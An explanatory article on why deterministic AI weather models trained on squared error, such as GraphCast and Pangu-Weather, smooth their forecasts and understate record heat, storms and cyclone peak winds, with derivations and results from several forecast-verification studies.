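# How squared-error training makes deterministic forecasters understate rare, high-stakes outcomes

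## Deterministic forecasts, ensembles and rare events

Squared-error training is one of the most common ways to build a forecasting model. Developers adjust the model to make the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened in past cases as small as they can. If the model can give only one answer per case, this training favours the average of all the outcomes still possible, which is seldom extreme. Such forecasts can be accurate over a whole year and still understate the few heatwaves and storms that people most need to be warned about.

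Most of the evidence comes from weather forecasting, where forecasters can check every forecast against the actual weather within days. A deterministic forecast gives a single predicted value, or a single state of the weather, for each starting condition, without probabilities. A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of each outcome.

### From one state of the atmosphere to the next

For more than half a century, forecasters have calculated the weather from the equations of atmospheric motion. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and stores a temperature, wind, pressure and humidity for each. The equations give the rate at which each quantity is changing. The computer uses these rates to move the whole grid forward by a short interval, then recalculates them from the new state and repeats the process until it reaches the forecast day. Clouds and gusts smaller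 than a cell cannot appear on the grid, so the model approximates their effects with formulas that introduce their own errors. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023) note in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* that a single ten-day simulation can take hours on a supercomputer with hundreds of nodes.

Forecasters measure progress in lead time, the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes. A forecast issued on Monday for Saturday has a lead time of five days. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) estimate that better observations, computers and models have added roughly one day of useful lead time per decade.

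Nobody measures the atmosphere in every grid cell, so the first state on the grid has to be estimated. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose models are the usual reference in this research, does this by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short forecast. Meteorologists call the result an analysis, and ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes it as the starting state for the next forecast.

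ECMWF's physics-based model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). For years its best-known product was the high-resolution forecast (HRES), a single ten-day forecast that ECMWF ran twice a day with 9 km between grid points and 137 vertical levels. ECMWF has since retired the name because its ensemble (explained below) reached the same resolution and the two products duplicated each other. In the literature, HRES is still the physics-based benchmark for AI models.

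An AI weather model does the same stepping with a neural network instead of the equations. The network learns the step from examples, nearly always taken from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. ERA5 estimates the state of the whole atmosphere for every hour over several decades, on a quarter-degree grid. The first data from its successor, ERA6, will likely be available at the end of 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

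GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, is a typical deterministic forecaster. It takes the current state of the world's weather and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022, *GraphCast*). Each state has 227 variables at each of about a million grid points, some 236 million numbers in all. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own output as the next input. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes under a minute on a single chip.

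Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss, so the choice of loss affects what the network learns. GraphCast's loss is the mean squared error (MSE) between its predicted state and the ERA5 state for the same time. The developers trained it on data from 1979 to 2017. The loss first covered a single six-hour step, and they then extended it in stages to twelve steps, or three days.

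Pangu-Weather, from Huawei Cloud, follows the same plan but uses four networks, which Bi and colleagues trained for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. It always takes the longest step that fits, so that less error accumulates. A 56-hour forecast takes two 24-hour steps, one 6-hour step and two 1-hour steps. Aurora, from Microsoft, is a larger model with 1.3 billion parameters, first trained on more than a million hours of varied atmospheric data, most of it simulated. All three models are deterministic. Some deterministic models minimise the absolute error, which is the size of the miss without squaring. This favours the median of the possible outcomes, whereas minimising squared error favours the mean.

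Judging any of these models also requires a record of what the weather did, and there are two in common use. HRES starts from ECMWF's operational analysis, which differs slightly from ERA5, so a comparison with ERA5 would charge HRES with an error before it had forecast anything. Lam and colleagues therefore assembled HRES-fc0, a dataset made of the starting fields of successive HRES runs ("fc0" stands for the forecast at step zero). They scored HRES against that and GraphCast against ERA5. HRES-fc0 has a second use: developers take a model trained on ERA5 and train it a little longer on these fields, a step known as fine-tuning, so that it works with the data a weather centre has in real time. The choice of record matters more than it may seem. If the test data come from the archive on which developers trained an AI model, the comparison unfairly favours that model, as Biegert, Zhang and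 colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*

### Why one starting state has many futures

An analysis is an estimate, and its small errors grow. A simple example is a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x, between 0 and 1, with 4x(1 − x). Sequences that start from 0.300 and 0.301 are still nearly equal after three steps, at 0.994 and 0.996, but after ten steps they are at 0.04 and 0.62. The rule contains no randomness, but it stretches small differences at most steps, so a difference in the third decimal place soon becomes as large as the quantity itself.

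The atmosphere behaves similarly, but it takes hundreds of millions of numbers to describe instead of one. Mathematicians call such systems chaotic. Slightly different states that all fit today's observations can lead to quite different weather several days later. A storm may cross the coast in one case and stay at sea in another. Forecasting centres therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions that together show the range of what could happen (ECMWF, *TIGGE at 20*, 2026). Thirteen centres now share their ensembles in a common archive.

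ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, has 51 members, each run out to 15 days. One member, the control, starts from the best estimate of the current state. For the other 50, ECMWF perturbs both the starting state and the model's physics, within the estimated range of their errors. If five of the 51 members show a gale at a port on Thursday, a forecaster can read that as a chance of about one in ten, before correcting for any known bias in the ensemble.

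ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, a page of its user guide, describes the control as one member among the others, not as the real forecast with the rest as a margin of error, and notes that it gives no estimate of its own uncertainty. The control scores better than any perturbed member on average over many forecasts, but another member may do better on a given day.

A single physics-based run is one possible weather history, with sharp fronts and deep storms that may be in the wrong place. A single forecast from a model trained on squared error is closer to a blend of many such histories. Biegert and colleagues point out that the two kinds of forecast have different targets, which makes it awkward to rank them on any one score.

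Weather centres now run both deterministic and ensemble AI models. ECMWF began running its own deterministic AI model, AIFS Single, operationally in February 2025. Four months later ECMWF (2025) added AIFS ENS, an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts, arguing that users get much more value from the full range of scenarios than from one forecast, however accurate. It reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on measures including surface temperature. ECMWF (2026) upgraded both systems, together with the IFS, on 12 May 2026 and stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora the same day. Many published tests on extreme weather therefore used models that ECMWF no longer runs daily.

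*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI ensemble model from Google DeepMind for forecasting hurricanes and other tropical cyclones. A version of it ran operationally for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025. The model's forecasts of storm track and strength are as accurate as those that leading operational models make with one day less lead time.

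Physics-based models are still needed, however. According to ECMWF, AIFS ENS takes its starting state from the IFS, though the centre is experimenting with forecasts made directly from observations. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compares AI, physics-based and hybrid models from 11 institutions under the World Meteorological Organization. It finds that the AI forecasts are highly accurate out to ten days but prone to smoothing, which is the loss of peaks and fine detail found in real weather. It also finds that current AI models cannot replace the physics-based ones outright, because they produce only some of the quantities that weather services must forecast.

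### Rare events in an average score

Claims that one model is more accurate than another usually rest on the root mean square error, or RMSE. For forecasts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_n$ it is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2}.$$

Taking the root returns the result to the original units, such as degrees. Four temperature forecasts that miss by 1, 1, 1 and 5 degrees have squared errors of 1, 1, 1 and 25. The mean of these is 7, so the RMSE is about 2.6 degrees. GraphCast's best-known result is that its RMSE was lower than that of HRES on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Messori and colleagues observe that such headline results average over the globe and over every day in the test period, although users often gain most from accurate forecasts of extremes.

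An average of that sort is poor at revealing large errors in rare cases. Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 is extreme and that every case has a squared error of 1, for a total of 1,000. If the squared error of the extreme case doubles, the total becomes 1,001. The mean rises by 0.1% and the RMSE by about half that, too little to notice in a table of results. If a new model instead reduces the squared error of the 999 ordinary cases by 1%, their total falls to about 989, so the squared error of the extreme case could grow almost elevenfold before the overall score got worse.

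Squaring offers some protection because it gives large misses more weight. If the model misses the extreme case by ten times the usual margin, the squared error there is 100 and the mean rises by 9.9%, which is hard to overlook. The rarity of extremes therefore explains how a good average score can hide moderate failures on them, but not why those failures lean towards values that are too mild.

Studies differ in how they define rare events. Many use a threshold such as the 95th percentile, which one value in twenty exceeds, so most of the events they collect are moderate. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used a stricter definition. They counted an event as record-breaking only if its value was beyond every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. They used ERA5 values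 at four times of day and kept separate records for heat, cold and wind.

Under this definition, a mild January afternoon counts as a heat record if no January in the reference period was as warm at that spot. Records are common, and 2020 alone had 162,751 for heat, 53,345 for wind and 32,991 for cold. Heat records outnumber cold ones by nearly five to one, as expected in a warming climate. The counts overstate the number of separate events, because a heatwave that covers a hundred cells can set a hundred records at once. The definition is useful because the reference period matches the years on which the developers trained the models, so a record is more extreme than any value in the training data for that place and month.

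### Missing information or a misleading objective

Suppose a deterministic model forecasts 31 °C and the day reaches 40 °C. The model may have lacked the information to identify 40 °C as a possibility, because nothing like it appeared in the training data or because the starting state held no sign of it. Or its internal calculations may have represented a 90% chance of 30 °C and a 10% chance of 40 °C, but its training objective rewarded it for reporting their average, 31 °C. The published forecast is the same in both cases, so it can't show which one caused the miss.

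Researchers disagree about how much each explanation accounts for. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall on records to extrapolation beyond the range of the training data. *Beyond the record* (2026) points out that the equations of motion have no special boundary at a historical record, whereas an AI model learns from a few decades of past states. Yet the same study finds that AI ensembles outperform leading physics-based systems on most variables and lead times, even beyond local records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports a similar result for heat. Bi and colleagues had already raised concerns about the training objective in 2023, writing that regression of any kind tends to converge on average values and listing the risk of underestimating extreme weather among the limitations of AI methods.

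The right fix depends on whether the model understates rare events because it lacks information or because of its training objective. If it lacks information, it needs other data or some physics, which a new loss function will not supply. If the objective is at fault, the same network with the same archive could give useful warnings once its developers train it to predict something other than the mean.

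## Why squared error rewards the average of possible outcomes

A few lines of algebra show that squared error favours the average of the possible outcomes, whether the forecast is for weather, rivers or share prices. We need measurements to tell whether a large neural network behaves as the algebra predicts, and those of GraphCast give a fairly clear answer.

### The best single forecast

Let $Y$ be an outcome that is still uncertain, and $x$ the single value that a forecaster issues for it. The conditional mean, $\mu$, is the average of all the outcomes possible given what the forecaster knows at the time. Split the error $Y - x$ into $Y - \mu$ and $\mu - x$, square the sum, and average over the possible outcomes:

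$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-x)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(Y-\mu)^2] + 2(\mu-x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y-\mu] + (\mu-x)^2.$$

The middle term is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out on average. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-x)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (\mu-x)^2.$$

The variance of $Y$ does not depend on the forecast. The other term is zero when $x = \mu$ and positive otherwise, so only the conditional mean minimizes expected squared error. This holds for a distribution of any shape with finite variance. Better data or a larger network may narrow the range of possible outcomes, but the best forecast under squared error is still the mean of the outcomes that remain possible.

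Expected absolute error is minimized by forecasting the median rather than the mean. Raising the forecast $x$ by a tiny amount reduces the error by that amount if the outcome lies above $x$, and increases it by the same amount if the outcome lies below. Raising $x$ therefore lowers the expected error as long as the outcome is more likely to lie above $x$ than below it. The expected error stops falling when the two chances are equal, which happens at the median.

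Suppose a river has a 95% chance of being at 2 m tomorrow and a 5% chance of being at 8 m, and its flood barrier is 6 m high. The mean level is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 8 = 2.3 m, and the median is 2 m. Four possible forecasts compare as follows.

| Forecast | Expected squared error (m²) | Expected absolute error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.80 | 0.30 |
| 2.3 m | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| 6 m | 15.40 | 3.90 |
| 8 m | 34.20 | 5.70 |

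The best forecast is the mean, 2.3 m, under squared error and the median, 2 m, under absolute error, and neither indicates a flood. The forecaster already has the exact probabilities, so more information about how the river usually behaves would not help. The mean would reach the top of the barrier only if the probability of the 8 m level rose to two thirds, and the median would stay at 2 m until that probability passed one half.

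The river will certainly not stand at the forecast level of 2.3 m. The same forecast also minimises the expected squared error for a different river that is sure to stand at exactly 2.3 m, so someone who receives only the number cannot tell the dangerous river from the safe one.

In training, a model gets one recorded outcome per case instead of a set of probabilities, but squared error still leads it to the average. If 100 past days had identical inputs, the model has to give the same answer for all of them, even if 95 led to 2 m and five led to 8 m. Under squared error, each day pulls the answer towards its own outcome with a strength proportional to the distance. At 2.3 m, the 95 ordinary days pull downwards with a total strength of 95 × 0.3 = 28.5 and the five flood days pull upwards with 5 × 5.7 = 28.5, so the answer settles there. Under absolute error, every day pulls equally hard regardless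 of distance, so the 95 outweigh the five and the answer settles at 2 m.

### Which feature of the distribution to report

Statisticians use the word functional for the feature of a probability distribution that a single forecast reports, such as its mean, median or 99th percentile. Gneiting (2009) argued in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that a request for a forecast is incomplete unless it specifies the functional or the loss. Either is enough, because the loss determines which forecast is best. A loss is consistent for a functional if reporting that functional gives the lowest expected loss, whatever the distribution. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. A loss that penalizes forecasts that are too low 99 times as much per metre as forecasts that are too high is consistent for the 99th percentile.

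For the river, the 99th percentile is 8 m. The same forecaster, with the same knowledge, would report 2 m, 2.3 m or 8 m depending on the loss.

Gneiting used a simulation to show that a loss can misrank forecasters when it does not match the functional they report, such as the mean or median. Three forecasters predict a volatile daily asset value 100,000 times. The statistician knows the process that generates the values and always reports the true conditional mean. The optimist always answers 5, and the pessimist always answers 0.05. The statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, despite using no information. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and the values are so skewed that their median is less than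 half their mean, so 0.05 works well as a substitute for the median. A statistician who reports the median instead has an average absolute error of 0.86, lower than any of the three.

The forecaster in such a contest may not be told what "best" means. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) notes that it is rarely obvious which functional a forecaster should report, and that the choice of loss can implicitly determine it. Developers of neural networks usually choose the functional this way, by picking a loss. Meteorologists have long favoured squared error by convention. In the 2008 volume of the journal *Monthly Weather Review*, Gneiting found 63 papers that summarised forecast performance as an average error, and 58 of them used squared error.

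Gneiting points out that some functionals have no consistent loss, meaning that no loss on a single forecast makes them the best answer for every distribution. One is conditional value-at-risk, a measure popular in finance that is roughly the average outcome in the worst 1% (or 5%) of cases.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* applies this reasoning to weather models, arguing that muted extremes follow directly from the target of squared-error training and so do not show that the model is deficient. This seems right about the network, since 2.3 m is the correct output for the objective its developers chose. But people behind the barrier would still be misled if they took 2.3 m as a forecast of the river's level.

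### Why forecasts vary less than the weather

The river concerns a single day. Over many days, the conditional mean also moves up and down, and it moves less than the outcomes do. Write $m$ for the conditional mean in each case, so that every outcome is $Y = m + (Y - m)$. The remainder $Y - m$ averages zero at every value of $m$, which makes it uncorrelated with $m$, and the variances therefore add:

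$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(m) + \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{information})].$$

This is the law of total variance. The last term is the average uncertainty that remains once the forecaster has used all the available information. Unless the outcome is fully predictable, that term is positive, so the best forecasts vary less than the outcomes.

Forecasts that vary moderately less than the outcomes can include far fewer extreme values. Suppose the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the best forecast is also normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.8 with them. The forecast then has a standard deviation of 0.8 and a variance of 0.64, and the remaining 0.36 of the outcomes' variance is unpredictable. The table shows how many outcomes and how many forecasts would exceed a high threshold.

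| Threshold (standard deviations above the mean) | Outcomes beyond it, per million | Forecasts beyond it, per million | Outcomes per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158,655 | 105,650 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 22,750 | 6,210 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 88 | 15 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.3 | 110 |

With a correlation of 0.8, which would count as good in many fields, the forecast passes three standard deviations only about one-fifteenth as often as the outcome does. The shortfall grows as the event becomes rarer, and it grows quickly as predictability falls. With a correlation of 0.6, as one might have at a longer lead time, the forecast would pass three standard deviations only about 1/4,700 as often as the outcome does.

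The forecast is still unbiased in the ordinary sense, because its average error over all cases is zero. It is also right on average at each forecast level. When the forecast is 2, the outcomes average 2. But when the outcome is 3, the forecasts average only 1.92, because the forecast captures 64% of the variance. People who look back after a disaster therefore see an understatement that a routine check of the average error will not show. The river forecast is likewise 0.3 m too high on 95 days in 100 and 5.7 m too low on the other five, so its errors cancel exactly.

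Stretching the forecasts in the example by a factor of 1.25 would make them vary as much as the outcomes. They would then exceed three standard deviations as often as the outcomes do. But the mean squared error would rise from 0.36 to 0.40, because many of the added extremes would fall on the wrong days. A developer who chooses between the two versions by squared error will therefore discard the one with a realistic number of extremes.

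Delefosse, Tavernier and colleagues (2026), in *MUNDO*, derive the same identity for a different task, estimating fine detail from coarse records, such as hourly weather from daily averages. The conditional mean reproduces every daily average exactly, but it varies less from hour to hour than the real weather does. The missing variation is exactly the part that the daily averages leave undetermined. They attribute this deficit to the squared-error criterion rather than to any class of model, and the derivation supports this because it involves no neural network.

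Averaging also weakens the extremes in physics-based forecasts. According to *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, the single HRES run predicted higher temperatures than the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of the cases where a heat record occurred in 2022. HRES had a finer grid than the ensemble at the time, which may explain some of the difference.

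### Misplaced storms on a map

Squared error heavily penalizes a forecast that puts a weather feature slightly out of place. Suppose a storm raises the wind by 20 m/s in one grid cell, and a forecast places the same storm in the next cell. The squared error is 400 in the cell where the storm occurred and 400 in the cell where it was forecast, for a total of 800. A forecast with no storm would have a total of only 400. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and it complicated the scoring of physics-based forecasts before models such as GraphCast appeared.

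The size of the penalty depends on the displacement relative to the size of the feature. Let the real pattern be a wave $A\cos(kx)$, and let the forecast contain the same wave shifted by a phase $\varphi$. Averaged over a full wavelength, each wave on its own has a mean square of $A^2/2$, and the product of the two averages $(A^2/2)\cos\varphi$. The mean squared error is therefore

$$\frac{A^2}{2} + \frac{A^2}{2} - 2\cdot\frac{A^2}{2}\cos\varphi = A^2(1-\cos\varphi).$$

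Leaving the wave out of the forecast gives a mean squared error of $A^2/2$. This is lower than the error from misplacing the wave once $1-\cos\varphi$ exceeds one half, which happens when the shift exceeds 60 degrees, or one sixth of a wavelength. A wave misplaced by a quarter of a wavelength produces twice the error of no wave, and one misplaced by half a wavelength, with peaks where the troughs should be, produces four times the error.

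For a wave 3,000 km long, then, a forecast may be up to 500 km out and still beat a blank map. For one 300 km long the margin is 50 km. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, derive the same formula and use it to compare large and small features. A displacement of 50 km costs about 1,300 times as much for a wave that repeats 200 times around the globe as for one of the same amplitude that repeats five times. (They give 1,600, using an approximation that only holds for small shifts. They also put the point at which omission wins at about half a wavelength, but the formula gives one sixth.)

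A model can also keep the wave and weaken it. With amplitude $B$ in the forecast, the squared error is $A^2/2 + B^2/2 - AB\cos\varphi$. The shift is unknown in advance, so what counts is the average of $\cos\varphi$ over the shifts that might occur, and the best amplitude is

$$B = A\,\mathbb{E}[\cos\varphi].$$

If the real wave is equally likely to lie 60 degrees to either side of the forecast wave, the average cosine is 0.5 and the best forecast shows the wave at half its strength. If the real wave is equally likely to be anywhere, the average is zero and the best forecast is flat. In both cases the best forecast is the conditional mean, which is weaker than the possible waves because their crests lie in different places.

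Blurring a forecast can therefore improve its score without adding any information. *A Machine Learning Outlook* (2023) gives an example from Storm Darcy, which brought snow and high winds to north-western Europe in February 2021. Blurring a five-day forecast from the American physics-based model lowered its RMSE. A neural network trained to correct the forecast lowered the RMSE by nearly three times as much, and its output was also somewhat blurred.

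AI models may therefore beat physics-based ones mainly by blurring their forecasts. Lam and colleagues tested this by comparing GraphCast with the physics-based HRES. They used 2017 data to fit the blur that minimised each model's squared error for each variable and lead time, then applied it to forecasts for 2018. HRES generally needed more blurring because GraphCast's forecasts were already somewhat blurred. The gap between the models narrowed, but GraphCast still had the lower error in 88% of the 1,380 comparisons, down from 90% before the blurring, so most of its lead on this measure reflects better prediction.

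### The best amplitude at each spatial scale

A real map contains patterns of all sizes, some far more predictable than others. In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025), Subich, Husain and colleagues at Canada's weather service work out what squared error rewards at each size. They use this analysis to design a modified loss meant to keep forecasts sharp.

They begin with a single variable. The outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the forecast has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. The expected squared error is

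$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma = \rho$. A forecast with a correlation of 0.8 should have a standard deviation of 0.8, as in the table above.

To apply this to a map, they express it as a sum of standard wave patterns on the sphere, known as spherical harmonics. The wavenumber $k$ is roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe, so that the wavelength is about 40,000 km divided by $k$. Patterns of different wavenumber do not overlap in the squared error, and the total is just the sum of the errors at each scale. If $a_k$ is the amplitude of the forecast at wavenumber $k$ and $b_k$ that of the real weather, then

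$$\text{MSE} = \sum_k \left(a_k^2 + b_k^2 - 2a_k b_k c_k\right).$$

Here $c_k$ is the coherence, which plays the role of the correlation. It is 1 if the forecast has every wave of that size in the right place and in proportion, and 0 if the forecast waves bear no relation to the real ones. The error at each scale is lowest when

$$\frac{a_k}{b_k} = c_k.$$

Squared error is lowest when the ratio of forecast to observed amplitude equals the coherence. When the forecast is nearly perfect, that means nearly full amplitude. When the coherence is 0.5, it means half the amplitude and a quarter of the energy, because energy is proportional to the square of amplitude. Small features lose their predictability sooner than large ones, so they fade first, and larger features follow as the lead time grows.

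Garg and colleagues reach an equivalent result by applying the law of total variance to each scale. The energy missing from the best squared-error forecast equals the variance that the starting state leaves unpredictable. They then compared ten AI models, starting from 30 dates spread over the year. By day five, forecasts from the seven models they list as trained on squared error had lost energy at fine scales, typically more than half of it at wavelengths around 500 km. By day 15, losses of that size had spread to wavelengths of about 1,300 km. The seven models have very different architectures, which suggests that the loss function is the common cause. The three models trained with other objectives, meant for forecasting a range of outcomes, kept most of their fine detail.

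The comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of the loss. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that Pangu-Weather, at least one of the seven, was trained on absolute error. The three sharper models also differ from the others in many ways besides their loss. Measurements on a single model provide better evidence.

### Smoothing in GraphCast

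Subich and colleagues tracked the amplitude ratio and the coherence during the training of a coarser version of GraphCast, with one degree between grid points. They measured both for waves about 400 km long in the temperature field about 1.5 km above sea level. The network's output was random at first, but the two quantities quickly moved close together and stayed close. The forecasts became smooth early in training, then gradually sharpened as the model learned to predict these waves, though never completely.

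This is stronger evidence than smoothing alone. Many things could make a network's output smooth, including a lack of capacity, but they would not obviously make the amplitude track the coherence throughout training. The result also shows that the model first reduces its error quickly by removing detail it cannot yet place, then more slowly by learning where the detail belongs.

Training over several steps adds more smoothing. Relatively few outcomes are possible six hours after a given starting state, so the conditional mean is still fairly sharp. A model trained on single steps can carry much of that detail forward for days, increasingly in the wrong places, because its loss doesn't include errors at later steps. Extending training to twelve six-hour steps adds errors up to three days ahead to the loss, and the model can reduce them by smoothing out misplaced detail. Subich and colleagues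 found that smoothing at longer lead times increased as training was extended this way.

Lam and colleagues had found the same connection by blurring the output of GraphCast versions trained over different numbers of steps. The extra blur began to help only beyond the lead time that training had covered. Up to that point, the model had already learned to blur by about the right amount. Training over only a few steps gives sharper forecasts but a worse RMSE at longer lead times. The missing blur explains only part of that difference, because versions trained over more steps remained more accurate even after Lam and colleagues had blurred all of them optimally. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) treats smoothing as a trade-off. Smoothing suppresses extremes, but it also helps to explain why deterministic models stay stable and skilful at large scales over many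 steps.

Subich and colleagues measured smoothing in the full-resolution GraphCast's forecasts for 2022. Fine scales had weakened after a single six-hour step, and the loss grew with lead time. They summarised it with an effective resolution, the wavelength at which a forecast has lost 25% of the energy found in the real weather. At five days, this was about 1,250 km, although the model's grid points are only about 28 km apart. They acknowledge that the 25% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and waves of that length still have 87% of their proper amplitude. Features a few hundred kilometres across, the size of many damaging storms, are weakened considerably more.

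Subich and colleagues continued training GraphCast with squared error and absolute error in turn. Absolute error gave moderately sharper forecasts at wavelengths between about 250 and 1,250 km, but they were still too smooth. This may be because absolute error rewards forecasting the median, which can also leave out unlikely events. If a small storm will strike one of twenty towns, all equally likely, each town has a 5% chance of being hit, and the median forecast for every town is no storm.

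Blurring has causes other than the loss function. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute it in part to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more readily than fine ones. This fits the formula, because its coherence term is the coherence the model achieves, which may be lower than the atmosphere allows. If a network has not learned to predict detail at some scale, squared error rewards it for removing that detail, even where a better network could have predicted it. Better models trained on the same loss may therefore recover some of the detail missing from GraphCast.

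The same study also distinguishes smoothing from another known flaw. AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, the very fast growth of tiny disturbances from small scales to large ones, and some researchers had blamed training towards a conditional mean. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 12 networks of identical design, all on squared error, to predict a simplified model of the atmosphere. Those given complete or nearly complete data showed rapid error growth similar to the butterfly effect, and those given only coarse data did not, so the cause in that case was the training data.

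### Why storm tracks survive and peak winds do not

Tropical cyclones drift with surrounding wind currents that are thousands of kilometres across. Squared-error training leaves patterns of that size almost unchanged and improves their prediction, but the cyclone itself is much smaller. Subich and colleagues report that GraphCast's five-day forecast of Hurricane Ian in 2022 placed the storm within about 125 km of its true position but made it unrealistically weak.

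Averaging over a storm's possible positions can weaken its winds without hiding its centre. Suppose the drop in pressure at the storm's centre is a smooth, round dip with a standard deviation of 100 km, and its position is uncertain by a standard deviation of 100 km both east to west and north to south. The average of all the possible dips is centred in the right place, but it is wider and only half as deep. For a weather system ten times as wide, the same uncertainty reduces the depth by 1%. A program that tracks storms by looking for the lowest pressure can easily find the centre in the averaged map. But the winds are weaker because they depend on how steeply the pressure changes, and the averaged dip has a much gentler slope.

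Averaging also makes forecast winds too weak because wind has a direction. GraphCast forecasts the west-to-east and south-to-north components of the wind separately, and users calculate the speed from the two. Suppose a northern-hemisphere cyclone is equally likely to pass just north or just south of a town. The town gets a westerly wind of 30 m/s if the cyclone passes to the north and an easterly of 30 m/s if it passes to the south. The average of each component is zero, so the best squared-error forecast shows calm even though a 30 m/s wind is certain. Each component is unbiased over many cases, but the speed calculated from them is too low whenever the direction is uncertain.

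By contrast, Subich and colleagues found hardly any smoothing in GraphCast's forecasts of temperature two metres above the ground, which they attributed to the strong influence of elevation. Elevation is fixed and the model receives it as an input, so the fine detail it creates in temperature is predictable, and minimizing squared error does not remove it. At weather stations across North America, the five-day forecasts had a realistic overall spread of temperatures, but their winds were too weak at every level from moderate to strong.

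However, that comparison pools all stations, so much of the spread in temperature comes from differences between hot and cold places. A model could reproduce those differences, and so produce realistic temperature maps, while still understating how far a heatwave departs from a town's normal temperature.

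## Forecasts of record-breaking weather and how scoring shapes the verdict

A model that forecasts something close to the conditional mean should put storms in roughly the right place but make them too weak. Tests on more than a thousand real storms confirm this. Tests on record heat, cold and wind are harder to interpret, because the ranking of AI and physics-based models depends on the scoring method.

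### Good tracks and weak storms

DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, tested four deterministic AI models on northern-hemisphere tropical cyclones from May to November 2023. The models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of Nvidia's FourCastNet, and all their forecasts started from the same American analysis. The researchers located the storms with a single tracking program and graded the forecasts by the rules the US National Hurricane Center applies to its own.

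Except for the older FourCastNet, the AI models predicted storm tracks about as accurately as ECMWF's physics-based model, one of the best available. Hurricane forecasters often average several models, and adding the four AI models to one such average reduced its five-day track error by 11%. By comparison, the Center's official five-day forecasts had been improving by about 2% a year.

The AI models forecast storms that were far too weak. Errors in maximum wind reached about 40 knots (21 m/s) after three days. The average shortfall was almost as large as the average error, so nearly every forecast was too low. Forecasters routinely adjust a model's output to match a storm's current strength. Even after this adjustment, the AI models did worse than a baseline that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the history of past storms.

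Some of the weakness probably comes from the training data, because ERA5 understates the peak winds of tropical cyclones. ECMWF's physics-based forecasts started about 20 knots too low and stayed near that level. The AI models' shortfall was larger than that within 12 hours and kept growing until about the third day, so DeMaria and colleagues looked for a second cause in the loss function.

DeMaria and colleagues took an idealised circular storm with a peak wind of 53 knots, 40 km from its centre, and moved it by 15 km, about as much as the AI models' track error grows in six hours. They then adjusted the peak wind and its radius in a storm at the original position to minimise the squared error against the displaced storm. The best match was weaker and broader. They repeated the step 28 times to represent a seven-day forecast. By day five the radius of the strongest winds had doubled, and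 the peak wind later levelled off close to the AI models' average. The AI models' storms weakened faster than the idealised one at first, which they attribute to both ERA5's weak storms and the double penalty.

Larger, midlatitude storms show the same pattern. Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, tracked 1,008 of these storms between October 2023 and March 2024 and compared seven AI models with the IFS. The AI models predicted the storms' positions about as accurately as the IFS out to ten days, and two did slightly better between days four and eight. But all seven underestimated peak winds from the first six hours onwards, while the IFS had no such bias.

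Resolution explains part of the difference. The IFS analysis has a finer grid than the AI models, so it contains sharper peaks. When Dacre and colleagues checked the AI forecasts against ERA5 instead, which has the same grid spacing as the models, the wind errors fell by 1.5 to 3 m/s. The better models still made peak winds 1 to 1.5 m/s too weak. Wind damage rises roughly with the cube of the speed, so a forecast of 23.5 m/s for a wind of 25 m/s understates the damage by about 17%. Pressures at the storm centres were also too high, by about 10 hPa at ten days in the worst models, and switching to ERA5 did not change this.

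FuXi, a model from Fudan University, uses one network for the first five days of a forecast and another, tuned for longer lead times, for the next five. Its error in peak wind doubles when the second network takes over. This fits the earlier finding that training at longer lead times adds smoothing, which may contribute to the error.

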